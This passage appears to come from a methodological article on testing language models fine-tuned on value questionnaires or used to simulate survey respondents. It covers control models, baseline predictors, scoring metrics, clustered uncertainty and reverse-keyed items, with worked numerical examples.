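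*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applied the method to 22 new survey questions, matching each to the most similarly worded of 135 questions from the previous year and using the old human answers as the prediction. When the new questions were ranked by their average answer, copying achieved a rank correlation of 0.22 with the true ranking, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.71 without any fine-tuning. Similar wording therefore seems to explain little of the model's success, although the copying method was crude. It compared words rather than meanings, matched four questions about travel to one about religious attendance, and did not align the answer scales.

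On one of the 22 questions, the model itself copied old answers. The question asked whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours. The earlier survey had also asked this, and each simulated respondent's profile included the old answer. Every simulated respondent repeated it, so the model's average was 0.36, exactly the same as in the earlier survey, while the new human average was 0.62.

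A weak copying baseline makes a model look better than it is, so testers should try several versions and keep the strongest. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) varied the number of similar questions its predictor used from 1 to 22. Using a single question was significantly worse than using more with one embedding model, but not with another. Testers should also report results for near-identical question pairs separately. Suh and colleagues found that a cosine similarity threshold of 0.87 caught all the identical question pairs in their data, but also flagged some pairs that weren't identical.

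A predictor that copies the rating of the nearest trained item will often be right on a new Security item, because the nearest trained item is usually about Security too. The informative test items are those closest to a trained item about a different value. Suppose a profile rates Security items 1 and Universalism items 5. "I want my country to be safe from its neighbours" might be closest to a trained Universalism item about peace between countries. The copying predictor would then answer 5, while a model that applies the profile's Security rating would answer 1.

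### Shuffling the ratings

A model that reproduces all its training ratings may have learned the pattern in them or memorised the whole list. To measure how much the model can memorise, researchers can randomly reassign the same ratings among the same statements and train again. This removes the pattern, so the new model must have memorised any training ratings it gets right.

This control comes from the randomisation test in statistics, in which a researcher shuffles the labels to see what results chance alone would produce. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) applied it to deep learning in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of images in ten categories, after replacing the true labels with random ones. One network learned 100% of the random training labels and scored 9.78% on new images, about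 what guessing would achieve. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly but scored 85.75% on new images. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything general or only memorised its training data. The real puzzle, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), is that networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalise well from true ones.

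Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, adapted the idea to language. They studied probes, small classifiers that read information such as a word's part of speech from a language model's internal states. Their control task gave every word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

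A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe did about as well on the real ones (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task may be trivial, because a lookup table can solve it by returning the stored tag for a known word and the most frequent tag for any other. Such a table would have nothing stored for held-out survey items, so it would give them all the most common training rating.

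For survey fine-tuning, trainers should shuffle ratings between statements and keep each statement's rating the same across its templates. If they shuffle individual rows instead, the same statement gets contradictory ratings and the model has no consistent set of ratings to memorise. In the split with 486 training statements, 63 are Security statements rated 1. After shuffling between statements, only about eight of those 1s are still on Security statements, and the other 55 are spread over the remaining values.

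The shuffled model can still drift towards low ratings because 13% of its training answers are now 1. If its original ratings averaged 4.5 and it learned only this frequency, its ratings on held-out items would fall by about

0.13 × (4.5 − 1) ≈ 0.45 points

for every value. If the Security model's ratings fall by 2.5 points on held-out Security items, roughly two of those points depend on which statements received the low ratings. That counts against simple memorisation, but not against a survey-bound rule, which depends on the same link.

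The shuffled model needs as many training steps as the real one, because stopping when performance on new statements no longer improves might end the shuffled run before the model has memorised anything. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a related delay in language models trained on sums that included some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although the training data never contained those answers, and they memorised the wrong answers only later.

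Random variation between runs also matters. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one-word answers to prompts unrelated to code. The answers came from a version of the same model that had extra training in coding. The small model then scored 51.2% on a coding test, compared with 46.2% for a control trained on shuffled answers and 46.7% for a control trained on the original model's own answers, much like a baseline-tuned model. The five-point advantage over the shuffled control came from four runs and had a 95% interval of 0.9 to 9.3 points. A value study with one run per condition could easily mistake random variation for an effect, or miss a real effect.

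### A predictor for the survey-bound rule

The survey-bound rule is simple enough to write down as a predictor. Items whose construct it recognises get the trained rating, and the rest keep their original one. Let m be the original mean rating, t the trained rating and q the share of held-out items it recognises. Then

predicted mean = q·t + (1 − q)·m

predicted drop = q·(m − t)

With an original mean of 4.5, a trained rating of 1 and 90% recognition, the predicted mean is 1.35 and the predicted drop is

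0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 3.15 points

A recognition rate of 90% is a reasonable assumption, since Han and colleagues found an average F1 score of 0.94 for matching items to constructs. The formula also assumes that recognised and unrecognised items have the same original mean. Testers can avoid this assumption by having the original model sort the held-out items before training, then applying the rule to each item separately.

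Nie and colleagues report average drops of 2.26 to 2.57 points for their three models. If the original mean were 4.5, a rule that recognised 65% to 73% of the items would produce drops of that size. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real starting means vary by model and value, but a drop smaller than 3.15 could still come from such a rule.

The predictor also accounts for some unwanted changes. If it misclassifies 5% of non-Security items as Security, the average non-Security rating falls by 0.05 × 3.5, or about 0.18 points. A tester who sees a few Conformity ratings fall along with Security might take this for a realistic link between neighbouring values, when the model has only misclassified some items.

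A large drop on held-out items therefore cannot by itself show a broader disposition. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the two predict it with different probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(drop | disposition) / P(drop | rule)

If a drop of about three points is equally likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the drop doesn't change the odds. A perfectly uniform drop may even favour the rule, because someone who cares less about safety in general might still want working brakes, whereas a model following the rule would give them a 1, like everything else it classes as Security.

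### When unrelated training changes the ratings

The comparisons so far assume that the model uses the rating scale the same way before and after training. Even without value training, models differ in how they use the scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that 27% of human answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.4% of answers from gpt-5.4-mini.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can considerably change how a model uses a rating scale. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied models trained to write insecure code. Earlier work had found that this training can cause harmful behaviour well outside programming. For models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, they compared the original with a version trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code. Each model answered the 30 scored items of the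 Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as care, fairness and respect for authority, on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered every item ten times in the role of each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

The original GPT-4o gave 19% of its answers at the ends of the scale. The share was 73% in the model trained on insecure code and 48% in the control model, which was trained on harmless, secure code. The harmless training thus accounts for 29 of the 54 points of increase, all of which a reader would have attributed to the harmful data without this control.

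The size of this side effect depends on the questionnaire. On a 44-item personality inventory, the original GPT-4o gave 29.8% of its answers at the ends of the scale, the secure-code version 27.1% and the insecure-code version 60.4%. Secure-code training had almost no effect there, so testers can't apply a correction from one questionnaire to another. Costa and Vicente also checked whether GPT-4o could still follow the answer instructions. All three versions looked up digits in a table correctly 300 times out of 300, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the change.

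A change in how a model uses the response scale can look like a change in its values. Training on insecure code raised GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's scores towards the top of the scale for most moral concerns when the models answered without playing a role. A tester who measured only respect for authority would have concluded that the training made these models more authoritarian.

Centring the scores doesn't correct for training that pushes answers towards both ends of the scale. For example, a model might rate Stimulation at 3 and Security at 5 in a two-value survey. After unrelated training that includes no ratings, it answers 1 wherever it used to answer 3 or less, and 6 everywhere else. Stimulation falls to 1 and Security rises to 6, so the centred scores go from −1 and +1 to −2.5 and +2.5, although the model still ranks the two values in the same order. Testers should therefore compare the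 full distribution of ratings, including those for non-target values, with the distributions from the baseline-tuned and shuffled models.

Scoring a model that gives the same answer to every question is an easy way to check the scoring method when the goal is to predict people's answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) scored an artificial model that always chooses the exact centre of the scale. This model has no opinions, so if it appears to agree more with one social group than another, the difference comes from how those groups use the scale.

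### Choosing controls on a budget

The predictors cost almost nothing, while each control model needs its own training run.

| Control | Extra training | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | Training caused low ratings that the model already gave |
| Baseline-tuned model | One run | The new ratings caused a change that any training on these prompts would cause |
| Model trained to lower another value | One run, or none if it already exists | A moral judgment shifted because of Security, when any similar disturbance would shift it |
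| Model trained on shuffled ratings | One run | A perfect training score, or a general drift towards 1, reflects learned value structure |
| Modal-answer baseline | None | The model understands respondents, when the questions are merely easy |
| Copy-the-nearest predictor | None | The model generalised, when the test items closely resemble trained ones |
| Survey-bound rule predictor | None | A large drop on held-out items proves a broader disposition |

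A study that trains a model on a value profile should compare it with at least the original model, a baseline-tuned model and the rule predictor. Training the Security model and the baseline-tuned model takes two runs, or about six hours at the speed Nie and colleagues report. A third run should train on shuffled ratings if the claim concerns memorisation, and otherwise repeat the Security training with a new random seed. A study that predicts people's answers should compare its model with at least the original model, the most common answer within each country and the copy-the-nearest predictor, none of which requires further training.

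## Measuring consistency across new items

Different ways of summarising the ratings from a trained model and its controls can lead to opposite conclusions. For instance, a model that always gives a country's most common answer predicts many respondents' answers correctly but makes the country look unanimous. The right measure depends on whether the trainers want the model to follow a chosen profile or to predict people's answers.

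### Comparing ratings with a chosen profile

Suppose trainers want a model to rate Security at 1 and leave other values alone. They test it on five held-out items.

| Held-out item | Baseline-tuned model | Intended rating | Security model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (locks) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Security (savings) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tradition | 4 | 4 | 3 |

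The target drop is the average fall on items of the target value:

target drop = mean of (rating before − rating after) = (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points

The non-target change is the average size of the change on all other items, whatever its direction:

non-target change = mean of |rating after − rating before| = (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67 points

Without the absolute values, the rise in Stimulation and the fall in Tradition would cancel out and the change would be zero. Nie and colleagues report both measures. However, random variation inflates an absolute change. If a model chooses between 4 and 5 with equal probability, two runs differ by a point half the time, which gives an average change of 0.5 without any training. Testers should therefore run the baseline-tuned model twice and report the difference between the runs next to the non-target change.

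Exact accuracy is the share of answers that equal the intended rating, here two out of five, or 40%. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the intended rating:

mean absolute error = mean of |answer − intended rating| = (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 points

A model that gets four of five items right and misses the fifth by three points has the same mean absolute error as one that misses three items by one point each, but its accuracy is 80% rather than 40%. Both measures can mislead when testers pool all the items. Security makes up about 13% of the held-out rows in Nie and colleagues' data, so if security is the target value, a model that learned nothing and repeated its original ratings could be 87% accurate. Testers should calculate accuracy and error separately for target and non-target items.

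### Comparing predictions with a population

Suppose 50% of people choose option 1 on a four-point question, 30% choose option 2, and 10% choose each of options 3 and 4. One predictor always answers 1. Another ignores the respondent's description and draws answers at random in the same proportions as the human answers.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below, and there are K options, then

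W₁ = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of |F_human(k) − F_model(k)|

For the predictor that always answers 1, this is |0.5 − 1| + |0.8 − 1| + |0.9 − 1| = 0.8 points. Many papers divide the result by K − 1 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Here, that gives 0.27.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m = (p + q)/2, then

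JSD = ½ · Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ · Σ q ln(q/m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no answers in common. It does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 4 both have a JSD of 0.69, while their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. Wasserstein distance is therefore better for rating scales, and JSD is better for unordered options or combinations of answers.

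Spread retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. The table compares the two predictors on all five measures.

| Measure | Always answers 1 | Random draws in human proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 50% | 36% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.8 | 0 |
| JSD | 0.22 | 0 |
| Spread retention | 0 | 1 |

The predictor with no variation scores better on accuracy and mean absolute error. The random predictor scores perfectly on the other three measures, although it uses no information about individuals. Accuracy can thus rise after survey training while the spread of answers falls, so a paper that reports only one of them gives an incomplete result. Spread retention can also mislead, because a model that answered 1 half the time and 4 the other half would have a spread retention of about 1.5 without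 resembling the population.

Researchers should calculate these measures for each country or group before averaging them. If the American and Chinese samples were the same size, a model that swapped the two countries' answers could still match the combined distribution perfectly.

### Cronbach's alpha

All the measures so far treat each item separately. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of items goes together across respondents. For r items,

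α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose 100 people say whether they are satisfied and whether they are happy. Forty say yes to both, 40 say no to both and 20 give mixed answers. With yes as 1 and no as 0, each item has a variance of 0.25 and the total score has a variance of 0.8:

α = 2 × (1 − 0.5/0.8) = 0.75

A simulator that answers each question separately might also produce 50 yes answers to each. But about 25 people would have each of the four combinations of answers, including 25 who are satisfied but unhappy. The variance of the total would be 0.5 and alpha would be 0, even though the JSD for both items is 0.

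A good simulator should match the human alpha, since a higher value isn't always better. If it gave identical answers to both questions, its alpha would be 1, making it more coherent than the people it is meant to represent. Alpha also requires several respondents who differ from one another. A model with one fixed profile is a single respondent, so alpha is undefined unless the model answers in many roles.

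| Measure | For a chosen profile | For a predicted population |
|---|---|---|
| Target drop | Main measure of the intended change | Not applicable |
| Non-target change | Main measure of side effects | Not applicable |
| Exact accuracy | Useful if target and non-target items are separate | Useful next to the modal-answer baseline |
| Mean absolute error | Shows near misses that accuracy counts as failures | Same, but rewards answers near the middle of the distribution |
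| Wasserstein-1 distance | Rarely needed, since the goal is a single rating | Main measure for rating scales |
| JSD | Shows how far answers move when the prompt changes | Suits unordered options and answer combinations |
| Spread retention | Not applicable | Shows whether the model makes people too alike |
| Cronbach's alpha | Only if the model plays many roles | Shows whether each respondent's answers fit together |

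### Two meanings of "consistent"

When a model's Security ratings fall, researchers may judge the consistency of its other ratings by two conflicting standards. Under the isolated-change standard, the other ratings should stay the same. Under the human-like-change standard, ratings of related and opposing values should shift as they do in people, following Schwartz's circle of values.

In the Israeli student data, Security had a correlation of 0.22 with Conformity and −0.30 with Stimulation. Someone two standard deviations lower on Security would therefore, on average, be 0.44 standard deviations lower on Conformity and 0.60 higher on Stimulation. If a model's ratings moved in exactly this way, its average non-target change on these two values would be 0.52 standard deviations. The isolated standard counts all of that as error. A model whose other ratings stayed still would be perfect by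 that standard and would miss the human pattern by the same 0.52. (Correlations across people are only a rough guide to how a single model should change.)

Nie and colleagues train the model to change its rating of a target statement while keeping its original ratings of all the others. Small changes in the non-target ratings therefore mean the training met its goal, but they don't show that the model's values were independent of one another, because the training would have suppressed any human-like links between them.

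Even if testers leave some non-target values out of the training data and report the direction of each change, they can compare at most nine values with the human pattern, so a loose match could easily occur by chance.

Whether the other values should change along with Security depends on the researcher's purpose. They need to stay constant to isolate the effect of Security on advice, but simulating someone who cares little about safety requires them to change too.

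### Why matching every item is not enough

When a model predicts a human population's answers, that population's real answers show directly how responses to different items should be related. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models reproduce these relationships on new items. It used the 21 human-values items of the European Social Survey, a version of the PVQ. The models were trained on nine items from four constructs (Universalism, Security, Achievement and Hedonism) and tested on twelve items from the other six, two for each.

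Huang and colleagues tested transfer in three conditions. The first used the six unseen constructs with respondents from the training countries, apparently the same 28,268 people whose other answers the models had trained on. The second used the four trained constructs with 7,312 people in five unseen countries. The third and hardest combined unseen constructs with unseen countries. The researchers never named the constructs in the prompts and used a separate group of countries to choose checkpoints.

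They also proved that the distribution of answers to each item doesn't determine how individual respondents answer across items. Suppose half the population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A simulator could have half its respondents answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the other half do the reverse. It would match the distribution for each question exactly, but no simulated respondent would give the same pair of answers as a real person.

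Their method, FR-LLM, handles the two problems separately.

1. One LoRA model learns to predict a single answer from a single question and the respondent's country, gender, age, education and type of home area. Averaging its predictions over people of the same country, gender and age group gives the share who should choose each option.
2. Another LoRA model learns from complete questionnaires. It sees a person's earlier answers while predicting the next, in random order. At test time it sees its own earlier answers instead, and it generates 16 complete questionnaires for each respondent.
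3. A final step changes how often each questionnaire appears, so that the shares for every item match those from the first model. It never edits an answer within a questionnaire.

The final step chooses the distribution Q that is closest to the generated distribution P and has the required shares. Its solution has the form

Q(y) ∝ P(y) × w₁(y₁) × w₂(y₂) × … × w_m(y_m)

where y is a complete set of m answers and each w depends on one answer only. The procedure adjusts the weights for one item, then for the next, and repeats until all the shares are right.

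For two yes-or-no questions, suppose 50% of generated questionnaires have yes answers to both, 30% have no answers to both, and 10% have each mixed combination. The share of yes answers is 60% on each question, but the first model predicts 50%. Reweighting the questionnaires to match that prediction gives 39.7% for yes to both, 39.7% for no to both and 10.3% for each mixed combination. A yes to one question still usually occurs with a yes to the other, and the odds ratio, which measures the link between the two answers, remains 15.

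The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Alpha error is the absolute difference between the model's alpha and the human alpha, averaged over constructs. Item JSD compares answers to single questions, and construct JSD compares combinations of answers within a construct. Lower is better in every column.

| Test | Method | Alpha error | Item JSD | Construct JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen constructs | No fine-tuning | .507 | .075 | .124 |
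| | Single-item fine-tuning | .363 | .024 | .037 |
| | Fixed-order questionnaire fine-tuning | .084 | .044 | .047 |
| | FR-LLM | .078 | .024 | .021 |
| Unseen countries | No fine-tuning | .625 | .084 | .175 |
| | Single-item fine-tuning | .493 | .014 | .039 |
| | Fixed-order questionnaire fine-tuning | .089 | .045 | .049 |
| | FR-LLM | .028 | .014 | .009 |
| Both unseen | No fine-tuning | .470 | .078 | .141 |
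| | Single-item fine-tuning | .378 | .038 | .061 |
| | Fixed-order questionnaire fine-tuning | .099 | .054 | .075 |
| | FR-LLM | .078 | .038 | .045 |

On unseen constructs, single-item fine-tuning cut item JSD from .075 to .024 but left an alpha error of .363. When a model answers each question separately, only the respondent's background links the answers, so its alpha is probably close to zero. Single-item fine-tuning also left alpha errors between .642 and .833 in a survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities. FR-LLM had the lowest alpha error and construct JSD in all 12 combinations of survey, model and transfer condition.

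Most of the improvement in alpha comes from letting the model see earlier answers. Fixed-order questionnaire fine-tuning already reduced the error in alpha to .084. Reweighting FR-LLM's questionnaires raised this error slightly, from .076 to .078, but lowered item JSD from .027 to .024 and construct JSD from .028 to .022.

Two random samples of the human respondents differ by only .007 on both alpha error and item JSD, so FR-LLM is still much less accurate than a real sample. It reproduces links within a construct better than links between constructs. For combinations of answers from two unseen constructs, its JSD was .059, compared with .099 for single-item fine-tuning and .247 without fine-tuning. These combinations are the study's closest test of the relationships in Schwartz's circle.

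In another test, Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on FR-LLM's questionnaires to predict a person's missing answer from their other answers. Its loss was 1.421, almost as good as the 1.411 of a model trained on human questionnaires. The method also worked with only 1,000 training respondents, with an alpha error of .066. This figure isn't directly comparable with .078 because the test group was smaller.

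The models had no training answers for the six unseen constructs, so memorisation can't explain these results. They could still come from a skill that only works on surveys. Models can already sort PVQ items by construct, and they could learn from the training questionnaires that people tend to answer related items alike. A model that combined the two would give coherent answers about Conformity or Stimulation without any change in how it weighs either value.

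### Structure in other 2026 studies

Three other studies from 2026 also found that models can match answers on average while getting the relationships between answers wrong. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small model represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was to fine-tune it with LoRA on each group's Reddit posts, and the other was to describe the group in a prompt. They asked the models 193 World Values Survey questions and calculated the correlation between group averages for each pair of questions.

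Fine-tuning matched the answers to individual questions better than prompting did. But its pattern of correlations between questions had a correlation of only .090 with the human pattern, compared with .158 for prompting. Two halves of the human data agreed at .999, so both methods missed nearly all of this pattern. When Williams and colleagues grouped the questions into 12 topics, prompting improved to .240 and fine-tuning fell to −.018.

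A model's answers can also be too consistent with one another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 questions to four models with no survey training and measured how much the correlations between their answers differed from those in human answers. When a Mistral model wrote out its reasoning and its answers were sampled, it came as close to average American answers as some Western countries are to one another. But its correlations were 1.62 away from the American ones on the paper's distance measure, while the human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. Its answers were also more strongly correlated overall than people's, so one answer predicted the others better than it would for a person.

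da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, looked at relationships between groups on the same question. If older Germans answer much like older Mexicans but unlike younger Germans, a good model should reproduce that pattern. They measured the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups, first for the human answers and then for the model's, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The median over 164 combinations of model, question and way of obtaining answers was .060. Median accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average normalised distance from each group's true answers, was .832. That sounds good, but in 157 of the 164 cases, giving every group the same overall survey average was at least as accurate.

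da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on survey answers from Germany or Mexico and tested them on four questions missing from the training data. Mexican fine-tuning moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, but the structure score within Mexico changed by only −.004. This isn't surprising, because the training targets were national averages and contained no information about differences within the country. Williams and colleagues' Reddit posts didn't link one person's survey answers either. Huang and colleagues trained on complete questionnaires and recovered much more of the structure. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that training data needs to contain the relationships that researchers want a model to learn.

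### Counting independent evidence

Ratings of one item in different templates tend to be similar, so they count for less than the same number of independent observations. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of rows per item and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item. For 20 items in 27 templates with a correlation of 0.6,

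design effect = 1 + 26 × 0.6 = 16.6

effective observations = 540 / 16.6 ≈ 33

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, treating all 540 rows as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.13 points around the average drop. With 33 effective observations, the interval is about ±0.5 points.

Adding templates barely increases the number of effective observations. With the same correlation, 20 items in five templates already give 29 effective observations, and unlimited templates would give only 33.3. Forty items in five templates would give 59, from just 200 rows. Testers should therefore focus on writing new items.

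Nie and colleagues' Universalism test has 540 rows, which fits this example of 20 items in 27 templates. For Falcon3 7B, they report a drop of 3.22 ± 0.01 points, where 0.01 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same items. It shows that the result is repeatable, but does not measure how much the drop would change with 20 different Universalism statements.

The remedy is to resample whole items:

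1. For each item, average the ratings over all templates and subtract the result from the baseline-tuned model's average for that item.
2. Draw 20 items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate their average drop.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way. If several items come from the same facet, the facet should be the cluster. Security has 14 held-out statements in Nie and colleagues' data but probably only seven facets, so a claim about Security in general depends on seven clusters.

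Even this method underestimates uncertainty with so few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard intervals fail on small evaluations, even when corrected for clusters, and considers Bayesian models that include the clusters explicitly. With 20 items or fewer, it also helps to plot the drop for every item so that readers can see whether all the ratings fell a little or a few fell a lot.

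The same problem affects studies that predict people's responses, however many respondents they have. Huang and colleagues average their alpha error over six unseen constructs, using one fine-tuning run. Williams and colleagues report an interval of .08 to .10 around their correlation of .090, but they resampled only the model's generated answers, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions or groups.

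### Changing the wording and the order of options

Averaging over templates can also hide a result that depends on one prompt format. Shen and colleagues asked models 206 World Values Survey questions using a plain prompt, a prompt that began the answer for the model, and a prompt with an unrelated example. They also reversed the option labels and replaced letters with numbers. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer changes. They used a Jensen-Shannon measure to detect shifts that leave the preferred answer the same. For example, a model's probability for one of two options can fall from 90% to 60%, a large change, without affecting the mismatch rate.

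Larger models were more stable, but none of the three methods of reading out answers eliminated the instability. Models that were sensitive to the prompt were usually sensitive to the answer options too. One purely technical source of error was that some models put most of their probability on the letter A with a space before it, which is a different token from A alone. Reading the probability of the wrong token could change more than half the answers.

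These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists. In a pilot with 256 respondents, Huang and colleagues reversed the option labels and found that predictions shifted by a JSD of .123 after single-item fine-tuning and .112 with FR-LLM. Both shifts are several times larger than the item JSD of .024 between either method's predictions and the human answers. The comparison is rough because the figures may not average over the same groups, but changing the labels could matter more than the difference between the two training methods.

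The way testers obtain answers from a model also affects the results. When Libovický took the Mistral model's most likely text instead of sampling, the mean squared difference between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from .022 to .188, which is larger than any difference he found between human populations.

Testers should therefore report the target drop separately for each template and for the original and reversed order of options, with every rating converted back to the same direction. If Security falls by 2.5 points in the original order and by 0.3 in the reversed order, reporting only the average of 1.4 would hide the difference. A gap that large would suggest the model had learned to prefer a digit or a position on the list. Running the baseline-tuned model on the same prompts shows how much of the gap was there before the Security ratings changed.

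## Separating a value from the wording of its items

Trainers who write fifty Security statements will probably use words such as "safe", "secure" and "protect" in most of them. A model can then produce the trained rating by responding to those words alone, and testing it on held-out statements won't reveal this if they contain the same words. Resampling items or holding out a whole facet doesn't solve the problem, because a new statement about debt may still mention "financial security".

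### Features that items share

Nie and colleagues found at least one word about constraint, such as "follow", "obey", "rules" or "respect", in 41 of the 55 Conformity statements (74.5%). If a model trained to lower Conformity learned to answer 1 whenever a statement contained one of these words, it would be right for those 41 statements. But their percentages imply that about 131 statements about other values also contain such a word, and those keep their original ratings. Training would therefore penalise this rule far more often than it rewarded it.

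Training on statements about other values discourages a model from relying on a feature of the target value's statements only if the other statements share that feature. If "safe" appears in most Security statements and almost nowhere else, the training data won't discourage the model from relying on that word. Testers can check for this before training by fitting a simple classifier based only on which words a statement contains. If the classifier can pick out 95% of the held-out Security statements, a model could pass the held-out test using vocabulary alone.

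Sentence form causes a different problem when every training statement endorses its value, because the model never has to distinguish a statement that endorses safety from one that merely mentions it. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave models a 57-item version of the PVQ, whose items begin "It is important to him/her" and name a goal, such as looking after friends and relatives. Items in this form always endorse their value, as do Nie and colleagues' statements. When every value uses the same form, though, a model can't use it to tell which value an item measures.

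### Reverse-keyed and negated statements

Testers can separate a value from its vocabulary by writing statements in which the two call for different ratings. In one example, a model has learned to rate "I avoid risks to my safety" at 1, on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

| Statement | Before training | If the model gives safety less weight | If safety words call for a 1 |
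|---|---|---|---|
| "I avoid risks to my safety." (trained) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I do not mind putting my safety at risk." (reverse-keyed) | 2 | 5 or 6 | 1 |
| "I do not avoid risks to my safety." (negated) | 2 | 5 or 6 | 1 |
| "I check the stove twice before I go out." (no safety words) | 5 | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| "I once wrote an essay about road safety." (mentions safety without endorsing it) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

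The negated statement differs from the trained one by only two words, so a model that rates both at 1 is not responding to the sentence's meaning. The stove statement helps to separate a rule about words from a rule about topics, because it contains no safety word but a model that classifies checking the stove as a Security matter would still rate it 1. A model could pass every test in the table with a rule that applies only to surveys, as long as the rule also depends on whether a statement endorses or rejects safety.

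Reverse-keyed statements should express indifference to the value, not attraction to its opposite. Someone who cares little about safety would accept "I do not mind putting my safety at risk" but need not accept "I love danger", which is closer to Stimulation. The response scale matters too. Nie and colleagues ask how much a statement motivates the model's actions, but not minding a risk hardly motivates any action. Even a model that had stopped caring about safety could reasonably give the first statement a low rating on that scale, so "how much is this like you" is a better question for this test.

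The opposing versions of Nie and colleagues' statements could serve as reverse-keyed items once people have checked them. The rating drops in their survey results come from statements that endorse the value, so we can't tell from them whether the models responded to the value's direction.

### Response bias and negation

A model can fail the reverse-keyed test even if the training did lower the value. It may simply prefer one end of the scale, a tendency called response bias. In people, the best-known form is acquiescence, or agreeing with statements whatever they claim. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this tendency from the attribute of interest with a simple model of each answer:

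answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the strength of the attribute and b is the response bias. The key k is +1 for an endorsing statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A change in θ therefore moves the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while b moves them in the same direction. If F is the average rating of the endorsing statements and R the average of the reverse-keyed ones, then

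estimated θ = m + (F − R)/2

estimated b = (F + R)/2 − m

The midpoint of a six-point scale is 3.5, which gives these results for Security:

| Model | F | R | Estimated θ | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Lower weight on safety | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety words call for a 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Lower weight on safety, and a lean towards low digits | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

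The word rule lowers the estimated value from 5 to 3.5, although the model no longer distinguishes caring about safety from not caring. A paper reporting only a combined Security score would present this as a modest but successful reduction. Testers should therefore publish F and R separately. They should also estimate b for the other values, because a rule about safety words changes b mainly for Security, while a general preference for low digits changes it for every value.

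Such biases are common in models without any survey training. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, average ratings of the endorsing and reverse-keyed statements about neuroticism correlated at −0.82, as expected if people read the content. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too. Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

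These percentages describe differences between models. If most models have similar personalities, bias will account for most of the differences even when each model responds to content to some extent. The result makes a test hard to trust if all its statements endorse the value, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't change a value. The bias is smaller in more capable models but still present. On the study's measure, average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The bias also ran in both directions, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that models agree too much.

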